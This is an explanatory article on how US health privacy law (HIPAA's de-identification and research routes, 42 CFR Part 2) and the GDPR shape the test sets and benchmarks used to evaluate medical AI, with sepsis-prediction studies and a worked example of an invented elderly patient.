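# How health privacy law limits the testing of medical AI

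## Why a medical AI test depends on access to patient records

Medical AI systems help with decisions about health. They range from models that warn hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating to chatbots that answer medical questions. Developers and hospitals judge these systems largely by running them on cases whose answers they already know. The most realistic cases are the records of real patients, which are confidential. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its broader European counterpart, restrict who may use these records and in what form, so they partly determine what a medical AI test contains.

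The quality of these tests matters because strong claims about medical AI depend on them. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), many reports of physician-level or "superhuman" performance come from narrow or controlled evaluations that leave out the uncertainty and incomplete information of everyday care.

### Test sets and benchmarks

A test set is the collection of cases developers use to score a finished system. The system must not have learned from those cases, or a high score may reflect only memorization. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed task and scoring rules, meant for comparing many systems.

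Several tests of medical AI concern sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's response to an infection. Patients can die if treatment is delayed, so hospitals want a warning hours ahead. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 contest run through PhysioNet, an online archive of medical data. Teams had to predict, for every hour of a patient's stay in intensive care, whether sepsis was coming. The organisers published 40,336 patients' records from two US hospital systems for training and kept 24,819 hidden for the final scoring. A warning six hours before onset earned the most points, while false alarms and missed cases lost points. A program that never raised an alarm scored 0 and a perfect one scored 1.

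Some of the hidden records came from a third hospital system that had supplied no training data. The entries generally did much worse there.

### From a hospital record to a published score

One of the contest's hospitals was Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its records are also the source of MIMIC, a family of de-identified data sets (stripped of identifying details) that researchers widely use to train and test medical AI. The MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology maintains MIMIC, according to *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*. One edition, MIMIC-III, covers about 59,000 intensive care admissions between 2001 and 2012.

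*Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (Tan, Froese and colleagues, 2026) uses MIMIC-III to study a model that predicts septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. The paper shows how a patient record leads to a score. First, a bedside monitor logs a heart rate or a laboratory returns a blood result, and the hospital keeps these entries to treat the patient. Once the identifying details are removed, the record enters MIMIC and a researcher can obtain it.

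Tan and colleagues dropped patients younger than 15, deleted implausible values and sorted the measurements into hourly slots counted from admission. They also needed correct answers to test against, but the data don't include clinicians' diagnoses of septic shock with the hour recorded, so they used a rule to determine the onset. A patient had to have signs of infection and at least two abnormal readings from a list of four (such as a heart rate above 90), then evidence of organ dysfunction, then a systolic blood pressure below 90 despite adequate fluids. The first hour that met the full rule counted as the onset.

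Next they split the admissions at random, with 80% for training, 5% for checks during training and 15%, or 7,546 admissions, for the test set. They filled gaps in the data with the last known value. The model produces a risk for each hour of each stay, and the usual summary of these risks is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For Boston, Tan and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.84), which they took from the 2019 paper that introduced the model.

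The Boston-trained model scored 0.77 on patients from Amsterdam. The interval for that score, 0.68 to 0.85, overlaps with Boston's, so this comparison alone does not establish a drop. A model trained in Amsterdam showed a clearer drop, from 0.89 on Amsterdam patients to 0.60 on Boston patients.

Privacy protection may be part of the explanation. The Amsterdam database gives age and weight in bands to make patients harder to re-identify, while the Boston database, MIMIC-III, mostly gives exact values. But the hospitals also differ in ways unrelated to privacy. Blood urea nitrogen, a common kidney measurement, is missing for 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. Tan and colleagues did not measure how much each difference contributed.

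### The gap between the test and real use

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) defines the evaluation-deployment gap as R_D − R_B. R_B is a system's average error on the benchmark, and R_D is its average error in deployment, on the patients, records and questions it handles in real use. A positive gap means the system does worse in practice than its test suggested.

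Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives an error rate, the share of pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. The Boston score of 0.83 gives R_B = 0.17. If the model were used at a hospital like Amsterdam's, R_D would be about 0.23 and the gap about 0.06.

Gaps can be far larger. Raman and colleagues reanalysed a randomised trial of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as medical assistants for the public. Given complete case descriptions written by doctors, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. When ordinary people described the same kind of problem in conversation and made the final decision themselves, they named the right condition 34% of the time. The error rate therefore rose from 0.05 (R_B) to 0.66 (R_D), a gap of 61 percentage points. By changing one condition at a time, Raman and colleagues attributed 12 of those points to patients' wording, 19 to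 the back-and-forth and 30 to what people did with the answers. Their explanation does not involve privacy law. They caution that the split depends on the order in which the conditions were changed and may not hold elsewhere.

### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, as *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) explains. Depression can't be measured directly with an instrument, as temperature can, so psychologists use a questionnaire and have to check that it really measures depression.

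Sepsis has the same difficulty, because several official definitions are in use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three definitions. Under the definition common in research, there were 5,832 cases and the model's AUROC was 0.89. Under a definition based on the one US hospitals use for quality reporting, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the one designed for public health surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85. A vendor could quote any of these three AUROCs as the model's ability to detect sepsis.

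External validity is the degree to which a result holds for patients, places and times outside the test. The best-known medical example is the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital record software. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the independent tests, which covered 11 sites and more than 920,000 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. At the worst site it was 0.54, barely better than chance.

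Epic has since replaced that model, though more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on local records. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. False alarms remain common. At a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

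Most studies still lack such checks. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* reviewed 75 studies in 2026, of which 27 reported a test on outside data and 3 reported a test on patients followed forward in time.

### Why testing is a secondary use

Every one of these tests needed patient records, which were made for the patients' care. Using such records for any other purpose is called secondary use. When a model reads a chart and alerts a nurse, the chart is being used for that patient's care. When researchers return to thousands of charts to count how often the alerts were right, that is secondary use, and the benefit goes mainly to later patients and to whoever built or bought the model.

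This is true even when the model runs live. In the Massachusetts study, the software scored every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the results.

A secondary use needs its own justification, and researchers justify it in different ways. Wong and colleagues worked with records inside each hospital, and the sites shared no patient data with each other. An ethics board at every site approved the study and waived the requirement for patients' consent on the ground that it was minimal-risk "secondary research". Tan and colleagues needed no ethics approval because both of their databases were already anonymised and publicly available, but they had to use the records as supplied, including Amsterdam's age bands.

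### What the published score leaves out

Privacy rules limit which hospital records can be used to test a medical AI and what information those records can contain. Neither the published score nor its confidence interval shows what was changed or removed.

Privacy law limits the records available for testing in four ways. Records can be altered, for example by removing real dates or replacing ages with age ranges. Patients can be missing because their hospital never released any data; Alaa and colleagues note that many hospitals are reluctant to share data for fear of breaking privacy regulations. Developers who cannot get records may test on substitutes such as exam questions. Only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records, according to a count cited in Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025). Finally,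 a good test set may exist but be available only to approved people, under a contract that limits what they do with it.

A little arithmetic shows why the score cannot reveal a missing group. Suppose that a share p of the deployment population consists of patients whose records could have entered the test set, and that the test measures the error on them correctly, as R_B. Call the error on everyone else R_out. Then

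R_D = p × R_B + (1 − p) × R_out

and the gap is (1 − p) × (R_out − R_B). With invented numbers: if the test could never have included 20% of patients, and the system errs on 30% of them but on 10% of the rest, its true error is 14%, while the test reports 10%. Collecting more records through the same filter makes the estimate of 10% more precise and brings it no closer to 14%. If the missing patients happen to be easier cases, the gap is negative and the test is too harsh.

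Confidence intervals computed the usual way do not show how well a model will perform at another hospital. Wong and colleagues used a standard method, redrawing patients at random from the test data 1,000 times and checking how much the score varied. This measures only the chance variation among patients already in the data. For Epic's version 2, the interval was 0.81 to 0.83 at the University of Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Both intervals are narrow, but either would be a badly wrong forecast for the other hospital.

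Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, measured how much model performance varied across 34 studies. The average AUROC was 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval, the range in which a comparable model's score would be expected to fall in a new setting, was wider, at 0.660 to 0.983. Fourteen of the studies used public data such as MIMIC, so the same patients appear repeatedly. When Lee and colleagues kept only one study from each family of public datasets, the average changed little (0.923) and the prediction interval stayed wide, so heavy reuse of MIMIC had not visibly inflated the average. However, the prediction interval is based only on places that have published results.

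This is a safety problem for patients. A system can pass its test and then fail on people the test didn't include, and the hospital that buys it couldn't predict this from the score. Epic's first model was running in hundreds of hospitals despite weak results in independent tests. In one of those tests, at Michigan, it flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest causes unrelated to privacy law. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly picking up suspicions doctors already had. But a large gap between a model's test score and its performance in hospitals can endanger patients whatever its cause.

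Sources disagree about how much the law is to blame for such gaps. Stanford HAI counts privacy among the barriers to sharing better test data, while *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts much of the blame on developers who choose exam questions because they are convenient.

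## How a patient record can lawfully become test data in the United States

Under the Privacy Rule, the regulation that contains most of HIPAA's detail, a hospital can lawfully turn a patient record into AI test data in five main ways. They differ in how much of the record remains and who may see it afterwards.

The rule applies to covered entities, which are health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data from one format to another) and health care providers that bill electronically, including nearly every hospital. These organisations must guard protected health information, or PHI. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes PHI in its guidance on de-identification as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. A laboratory report with a patient's name on it is PHI, but a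 report that gives only the average age of a health plan's members is not.

An invented patient makes the routes easier to follow. A 91-year-old woman enters hospital with sepsis on 3 March 2025 and goes home on 12 March. Her chart holds hourly heart rates and blood results, her name and address, a medical record number, the serial number of her pacemaker, and a photograph of her face, because the infection began in the skin of her cheek. A doctor's note mentions that she is the mayor of her town and gives her son's telephone number. The area covered by the first three digits of her ZIP code has 15,000 inhabitants.

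### Safe Harbor

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to her relatives, employers or household members. The list is in section 164.514 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online in eCFR as *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. Fourteen of the 18 are simply deleted: names, telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, health plan numbers, account numbers, licence numbers, vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses, IP addresses and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. In the mayor's record, the hospital deletes her name, her pacemaker number and her son's telephone number.

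Dates, ages, places and images have more detailed rules. For any date directly related to the patient, such as birth, admission, discharge or death, only the year can stay. Her admission on 3 March 2025 and discharge on 12 March 2025 both become 2025, as do the dates of her blood tests. The list of identifiers to remove doesn't include durations, so the file can still show that she stayed nine days.

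The hospital can keep ages up to 89. It must delete any higher age or replace it with the single category "90 or older", and it must also delete any date that would reveal such an age. It must therefore delete the mayor's birth year, though it could keep a younger patient's.

The hospital may keep the name of the state but must remove every smaller area, including the county and the city, with one exception. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the ZIP codes that begin with them together contain more than 20,000 people, according to current Census Bureau data. Otherwise, it must change the digits to 000, as it must for the mayor.

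Full-face photographs "and any comparable images" must also be removed. The last item is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". No item on the list mentions public office, but the remark in the doctor's note falls under the catch-all because few states have a mayor over 90.

Deleting the 18 items is not enough if the hospital has actual knowledge that what remains could identify her, alone or combined with other information. It would have that knowledge if the staff preparing the file knew that a newspaper had reported her illness.

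The remaining record describes a woman aged 90 or older, in a named state, who had sepsis in 2025, and it includes a full set of heart rates and blood results. The Privacy Rule no longer applies to this record, so the hospital can post it online, give it to any company or sell it. HHS acknowledges that a very small risk of identification remains.

The hospital may also keep a code that links the file back to the chart, for example to add a later outcome. It must not derive the code from information about the patient, for instance by scrambling a Social Security number, and it must not disclose the method of re-identification.

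### Expert Determination

Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgment rather than a checklist. A person with knowledge and experience of accepted statistical methods for making data non-identifiable must conclude that the risk is very small that an anticipated recipient could use the file, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify someone in it. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "very small". The expert must document the methods and results of the analysis.

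This lets the hospital keep some details by giving up others. If the test depends on the season and not on the place, an expert might let the hospital keep the mayor's month of admission and replace her state with a region of the country. HHS notes that de-identification always loses some information, and that hospitals may want to choose the method that loses the least.

The expert determination standard concerns the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, so a laboratory under contract might get a fuller version of the file than the general public. If the hospital plans to publish the file, the expert must consider everyone who could read it, including people who already know that a particular patient was ill. A file that meets the standard has the same legal status as a Safe Harbor file.

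### Limited data set

A limited data set keeps much more, and it remains PHI. The hospital removes 16 direct identifiers, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers, record numbers, device numbers and full-face photographs. The list has no catch-all item for unique characteristics. Full dates, exact ages, towns and five-digit ZIP codes can stay. A tester could see a 91-year-old from a named town, admitted on 3 March and discharged on 12 March, with the date of every blood test.

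To receive a limited data set, the recipient must sign a data use agreement that states what it may do with the data and who may use or receive them. The recipient promises to apply safeguards, to report any use outside the agreement, to hold its own agents to the same terms, and not to identify or contact the patients. The hospital may share a limited data set only for research, public health or health care operations, which include checking its own quality. If the hospital learns that the recipient keeps breaking the agreement and cannot get it to stop, the hospital must stop sharing data and report the matter to HHS.

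HIPAA does not require the patient's signature or a review board's approval for this route, though separate federal rules on human research may require a review. An outside firm can prepare the data. In an example from HHS, a researcher needs to know patients' counties but the hospital holds only their postal addresses, so a contractor may see the addresses and convert them to counties.

A benchmark built this way can't be posted on an open website, because the agreement has to limit who receives it. Anyone who wants to rerun the test also has to be covered by an agreement.

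### Authorization and waiver

A hospital can also ask the patient for permission. A valid authorization under section 164.508 is a signed form that describes the information, why it will be disclosed, by whom and to whom. The form must also tell the patient that she can revoke her permission and that the recipient might not be bound by HIPAA. The hospital then has to remove only what the form excludes. Even a photograph could appear in a public test set if the form clearly covered publication. Authorization is difficult to use at scale, because a test on 20,000 past admissions would need 20,000 signatures, many of them from people who have moved, died or lost the capacity to decide.

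For such cases section 164.512(i) allows a waiver. An institutional review board (the ethics committee that oversees research on people) or a similar privacy board can approve the use of records without authorization if it makes three findings:

- The use involves no more than minimal risk to privacy. At the least, this requires a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity unless there is a good reason to keep them, and a written assurance that the researchers will not reuse or pass on the information, with narrow exceptions.
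- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- They could not practicably do it without the identifiable information.

With a waiver, researchers can use the real dates in the mayor's record and the full text of her notes. This suits a study inside the hospital, such as the four-site test of Epic's updated sepsis model, where the ethics boards waived consent. The researchers have promised not to pass the records on, so they can publish their results but not the records themselves. The hospital can separately release a de-identified version of the data.

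The same section also allows a researcher to look through records while preparing a study, for instance to check whether a hospital has enough sepsis cases to test on, as long as the researcher removes no PHI from the hospital.

| Route | What the hospital removes | Main condition | Who may receive the data | Open publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 18 kinds of identifier, including dates below the year, exact ages over 89 and most geography | No actual knowledge that the rest identifies anyone | Anyone | Yes |
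| Expert Determination | Whatever the expert finds necessary | Documented finding that the risk is very small | The recipients the expert had in mind | Yes, if the expert assessed the risk for public release |
| Limited data set | 16 direct identifiers; dates, ages, towns and ZIP codes can stay | Data use agreement; only for research, public health or operations | Those the agreement allows | No |
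| Patient authorization | Only what the form excludes | Patient's signature | Those the form describes | Only if the form covers it |
| Waiver by a review board | No fixed list, but the study gets only what it needs | Minimal privacy risk; study impracticable without the waiver and the PHI | Researchers in the approved study | No |

### Checking a tool at home and building a shared benchmark

A hospital that tests a model for its own purposes may not need any of these routes. HIPAA lets it use PHI for health care operations without asking patients. Section 164.501 counts "quality assessment and improvement activities" as operations, provided that obtaining generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. It defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

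Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model over last year's 5,000 intensive care charts to decide whether to leave the alarm switched on. HIPAA treats this as health care operations, so staff can use real dates, exact ages and complete notes without patients' signed authorization or a review board's approval. If the same staff run the same test mainly to tell the field how well the model works, it is research, and they need a waiver or another of the routes above. The classification depends on the primary purpose, so publishing the results doesn't by itself make the project research. The primary purpose can be unclear, and a cautious hospital will send a doubtful project to its review board.

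A shared benchmark is much harder to describe as health care operations. Its purpose is to compare many systems for many users, which is close to the definition of generalizable knowledge. It also requires the hospital to release records or give outsiders access to them. Under section 164.506, one hospital can send PHI to another for the second hospital's quality checks only if both have had a relationship with the patient and the information concerns that relationship. Two hospitals with different patients therefore can't exchange charts on this basis to test whether a model works at both.

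HIPAA does not stop a hospital from publishing a performance score, such as an AUROC for 5,000 patients, because the score identifies nobody. But other people cannot use the score to rerun the test, inspect the cases or try a rival model on them. The most realistic test uses complete local records, and the law makes it easiest to run that test in private, since most of the paperwork applies when a hospital shares the records so that others can check the result.

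### Vendors, minimum necessary and sales

Much of the testing involves outside companies. A firm that handles PHI on a hospital's behalf, such as a software vendor or a data-labelling company, is a business associate. A contract called a business associate agreement limits what it may do with the records. According to HHS, the firm may de-identify PHI only to the extent that the agreement authorises.

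A vendor that stores millions of charts for its customers can make a Safe Harbor copy for its own benchmark only if its contract grants that right. The Privacy Rule doesn't restrict what happens to the copy afterwards.

A business associate that serves several hospitals may, with their permission, combine their protected health information to analyze those hospitals' own operations. A vendor could therefore compare its model's error rates across its customers and tell them the results. Independent researchers would not have access to the underlying cases, so vendors can know more than anyone else about how their models vary between hospitals.

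The minimum necessary standard applies whenever a hospital uses PHI for testing without the patient's authorization. The hospital must decide which staff need access to which information, and must limit what it discloses to the amount reasonably necessary for the purpose. It may reasonably rely on a researcher's waiver documents to show what a study needs. No one may use or disclose an entire medical record without specifically justifying the need for all of it.

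This standard is easy to meet when testing a model that reads six vital signs. Testing a language model that summarises a patient's complete history is harder, because a fair test has to supply that whole history. The hospital can justify doing so, but it has to explain why the test needs the full record. Under the same standard, it would probably also remove the remark about the mayor's office, even though the list of identifiers that must be removed from a limited data set does not mention such remarks.

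Section 164.502 also prohibits a covered entity or business associate from selling PHI without the patient's authorization. Selling includes any disclosure in return for payment or another benefit from the recipient. An exception for research allows a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data. The prohibition applies to limited data sets, which are still PHI, but not to de-identified files, so a hospital that wants to earn money from test data has a reason to remove the dates.

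### Stricter laws, and health chats outside HIPAA

HIPAA sets a minimum, and state laws can go further. ADA News' *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices' records access requirements* (2026) says dentists must also follow any stricter state privacy protections. Some states give extra protection to HIV tests, genetic information or mental health records. A benchmark that uses records from hospitals in ten states may have to meet ten sets of conditions, or leave out records whose conditions are hard to meet.

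A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers records from federally assisted programmes for substance use disorders. HHS brought it closer to HIPAA with a 2024 rule whose changes took effect on 16 February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *HHS Aligns Part 2 Program Confidentiality Rules with HIPAA Standards* (2025). ICD10monitor's *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About* explains that a patient can now sign a single consent for treatment, payment and operations. A hospital that receives records under that consent can pass them on under HIPAA's rules.

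Such a consent can cover a hospital's own check of an AI tool. Section 2.52 separately allows disclosure for research without consent if the project satisfies HIPAA's research conditions or the federal rules on human research. But researchers may include the data in their reports only in aggregate, de-identified form. On its face, that leaves little room for publishing a test set of individual addiction records.

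Conversations with consumer health chatbots are usually outside HIPAA. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is not a provider, a health plan or a clearinghouse, and it is not a business associate unless it acts for one of them. A person's description of her fever is PHI if she types it into a hospital's own chatbot, but HIPAA does not apply if she types it into a general-purpose app. The company's privacy policy, consumer protection law and some state laws still apply. These companies can therefore hold many realistic test conversations that no hospital has, and HIPAA neither restricts their use of them nor gives outside researchers a way to obtain them.

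### What HHS changed in 2025 and 2026

On 19 December 2025, HHS announced a request for information on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. It invited comments on regulation, payment, and research and development. In the announcement, HHS stressed interoperability, the ability of different record systems to exchange information, and said that patient data should be used only as HIPAA allows. The announcement does not mention de-identification or test sets.

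The larger change was a revision of the Privacy Rule itself, which HHS had proposed in January 2021. In July 2026, Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reported that the final version was due in August. HHS published it on 19 November, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's audit office. Hospitals must comply by 19 July 2027, according to Gayed's investment newsletter *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (2026).

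The new rule mostly covers patients' access to their own records and care coordination. Hospitals must answer a patient's request within 15 days, down from 30, with one possible extension. They can't charge for access through a portal or a personal health app. They may share PHI with social services and community organisations to coordinate a patient's care, and they no longer have to collect signatures from patients acknowledging a privacy notice.

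The five routes appear to be unchanged. The summary of major provisions in HHS's *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2021) contains no change to research or de-identification. Neither Gayed nor Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports one in the final version.

Two of the proposals were related to this subject. NCVHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), a set of HHS slides for an advisory committee, describes one as a minor edit to the definition of health care operations, clarifying that it includes a health plan's care coordination for individual members. The other was an exception to the minimum necessary standard, also for coordinating an individual's care. Neither would help someone test a model on thousands of past patients.

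HHS has also postponed its proposed changes to the Security Rule, the part of HIPAA on safeguarding electronic records. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in July 2026 that the target date had moved from May 2026 to July 2027. The firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals.

The new access rights could still affect testing indirectly. Pennic explains that the final rule defines a personal health application as a consumer app that neither a covered entity nor a business associate runs. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026) adds that a patient's right of access now expressly includes receiving electronic records through such an app, if the hospital can produce them in that form. HIPAA does not restrict what patients do with their own copies, so the mayor could download her chart, with every date intact,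 and give it to a team building a benchmark.

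## How European and British rules treat the same record

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the European Union, including the chatbot companies that HIPAA does not cover. It has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to delete. Someone building a test set from European records must either justify using them or show that they are now anonymous, in which case the GDPR does not apply.

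Suppose the 91-year-old mayor had fallen ill in a European town, and her hospital wanted to put her record in a sepsis test set.

### From care to research

Purpose limitation is the first obstacle. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use them for conflicting ones. The hospital recorded the mayor's heart rate to treat her. But under Article 5, scientific research does not count as a conflicting purpose if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place.

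A lot therefore depends on whether building a benchmark is scientific research. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines research in its binding provisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines in April 2026. Its summary of them (EDPB, 2026) lists six factors: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiability, independence, the aims of the research, and its potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways. A project that meets all six can be presumed to be research. Otherwise, the people running it have to argue that it qualifies. A university team that publishes its protocol and scoring code would probably qualify. A vendor that scores its own product on the same records and publishes only the best figure would have trouble showing verifiability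 and independence.

The hospital also needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a task in the public interest, because the research exception doesn't supply one. The EDPB says the hospital must check that the basis on which it first collected the data also suits the research.

Article 9 then bans the processing of health data altogether, along with genetic data and data on ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Four exceptions matter here:

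- The patient gives explicit consent.
- The processing is necessary for providing care or managing health services.
- It serves a public interest in public health, such as high standards of quality and safety in care or medical devices.
- It is necessary for scientific research, on the basis of EU or national law that is proportionate and protects patients.

A hospital that tests a sepsis alarm on last year's patient records for its own purposes may be able to use the exception for managing health services, much as a US hospital relies on health care operations. A shared benchmark more naturally falls under the research exception. That exception depends on national law, so a benchmark with hospitals in ten countries may have to meet ten different sets of conditions.

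The EDPB accepts "broad consent" to research whose exact purposes are not yet known, if researchers add safeguards to make up for the vagueness. Researchers can also ask patients for consent again as each project takes shape. To get consent for records of past admissions, though, the hospital still has to find the patients.

Article 89 sets the research safeguards. Researchers must use no more data than they need, and if they can reach their goal with data that no longer identify anyone, they must do so. A common intermediate step is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes and keeps the key elsewhere. National law may also limit patients' rights to see their data, correct them or object to their use in research. Such limits matter for a benchmark because, if patients leave a test set after ten systems have run on it, the eleventh is tested on slightly different data.

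### The test for anonymous data

None of this applies if the record is anonymous. Recital 26 of the GDPR, which VeraSafe's *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data* reproduces, sets the test for anonymity. The test takes account of all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation or anyone else to identify a person, including singling the person out.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation adopted in July, turn this into a procedure. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. A file is safely anonymous if it passes three criteria:

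- **No Record Isolation:** no patient has a unique combination of values in the file.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to other information about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the file to learn something specific about an individual that general knowledge would not have told them.

If a record fails a criterion, the hospital still has to check whether someone could really single out a patient.

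If the mayor's Safe Harbor file named a European region instead of a US state, it would still show her sex, age group and illness, along with nine days of heart rates and blood results.

The file fails the isolation criterion because no two patients have the same nine days of hourly readings. The readings may be hard to link to anything else. The EDPB gives physiological states that vary over time as an example of data likely to pass the linkage criterion, provided that many patients have similar values. Her age, sex, region and illness are easier to link. If a local newspaper reported that the elderly mayor was in hospital with sepsis, a reader could match her to the record and learn her blood results, including any that point to another disease.

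Under Safe Harbor, the newspaper article matters only if the hospital has actual knowledge that the file could identify her. Under the European test, it matters if somebody who gets the file could reasonably find the article. The EDPB lists investigative journalists among the people to consider when a patient is in the public eye, as a mayor is. It also lists neighbours, colleagues, rogue employees and criminals, though not every case requires considering all of them.

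One identifiable patient is enough to bring a whole file under the GDPR. If a test set holds 5,000 patient records and only the mayor's is identifiable, the hospital must treat all 5,000 as personal data unless it separates hers from the rest.

The same file could still be anonymous somewhere else. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute with a table of patients' sex, birth year, shortened postcode and diagnosis. Safe Harbor would usually allow all four fields for patients under 90. The institute has deleted the original data and keeps the table under strong security. It considers its own staff, accidental recipients, hackers and public authorities, and concludes that none of them would know that a particular person was in the table. Friends and relatives might know, but are very unlikely to get the table. If the institute published it, the table would no longer be anonymous, because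 a relative who knew that someone had taken part could look for the matching diagnosis.

The European test for anonymity is closer to Expert Determination than to Safe Harbor, since the result depends on who can access the data. But contracts count for less than an American tester might expect. According to the EDPB, a contractual ban on re-identification is not a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection, so a data use agreement alone won't make a limited data set anonymous in Europe.

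Anonymous data can also become identifiable over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and it recommends periodic reassessment. This is a problem for a public benchmark, because nobody can recall the copies already distributed.

The hospital can't avoid Article 9 by anonymising the record first, because anonymisation is itself a use of health data and needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception. If the anonymisation serves the same purpose as the original use, the legal basis and exception for that use will usually cover it too.

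### Coded records and the ruling in EDPS v SRB

Researchers often receive records with a code in place of the name, while the hospital keeps the key. For years it was unclear whether such records were personal data for the researchers. The EU's highest court addressed the question on 4 September 2025 in a case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It passed some of the comments, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The EDPS agreed, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

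The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) finds that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, with no need for further analysis. It also finds that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But an organisation's duty to tell people which recipients will get their data arises when it collects the data, so the duty depends on whether the organisation, rather than the recipient, could identify those people. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

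According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the second finding applies only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify people by cross-checking with other information.

The ruling interpreted the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the ruling's reasoning to the GDPR. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts alone don't identify anyone, and the institute decides for itself how to use them. Whether they are personal data for the institute therefore depends on whether it could find out who the patients are.

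The mayor's record could therefore be personal data at her hospital and anonymous at a testing laboratory. The hospital must still tell patients about the laboratory. The laboratory cannot treat the record as anonymous if it only runs the test on the hospital's instructions, or if it is likely to pass the file to somebody who could identify her. The ruling helps a laboratory that keeps the records to itself more than one that wants to publish them as a benchmark.

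### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative view into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), objected in a joint statement that the change went beyond the Court's case law and would considerably narrow the concept of personal data.

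The member states agreed with them. The Council, where national governments sit, settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An earlier Council compromise put this wording in a new Article 29a.

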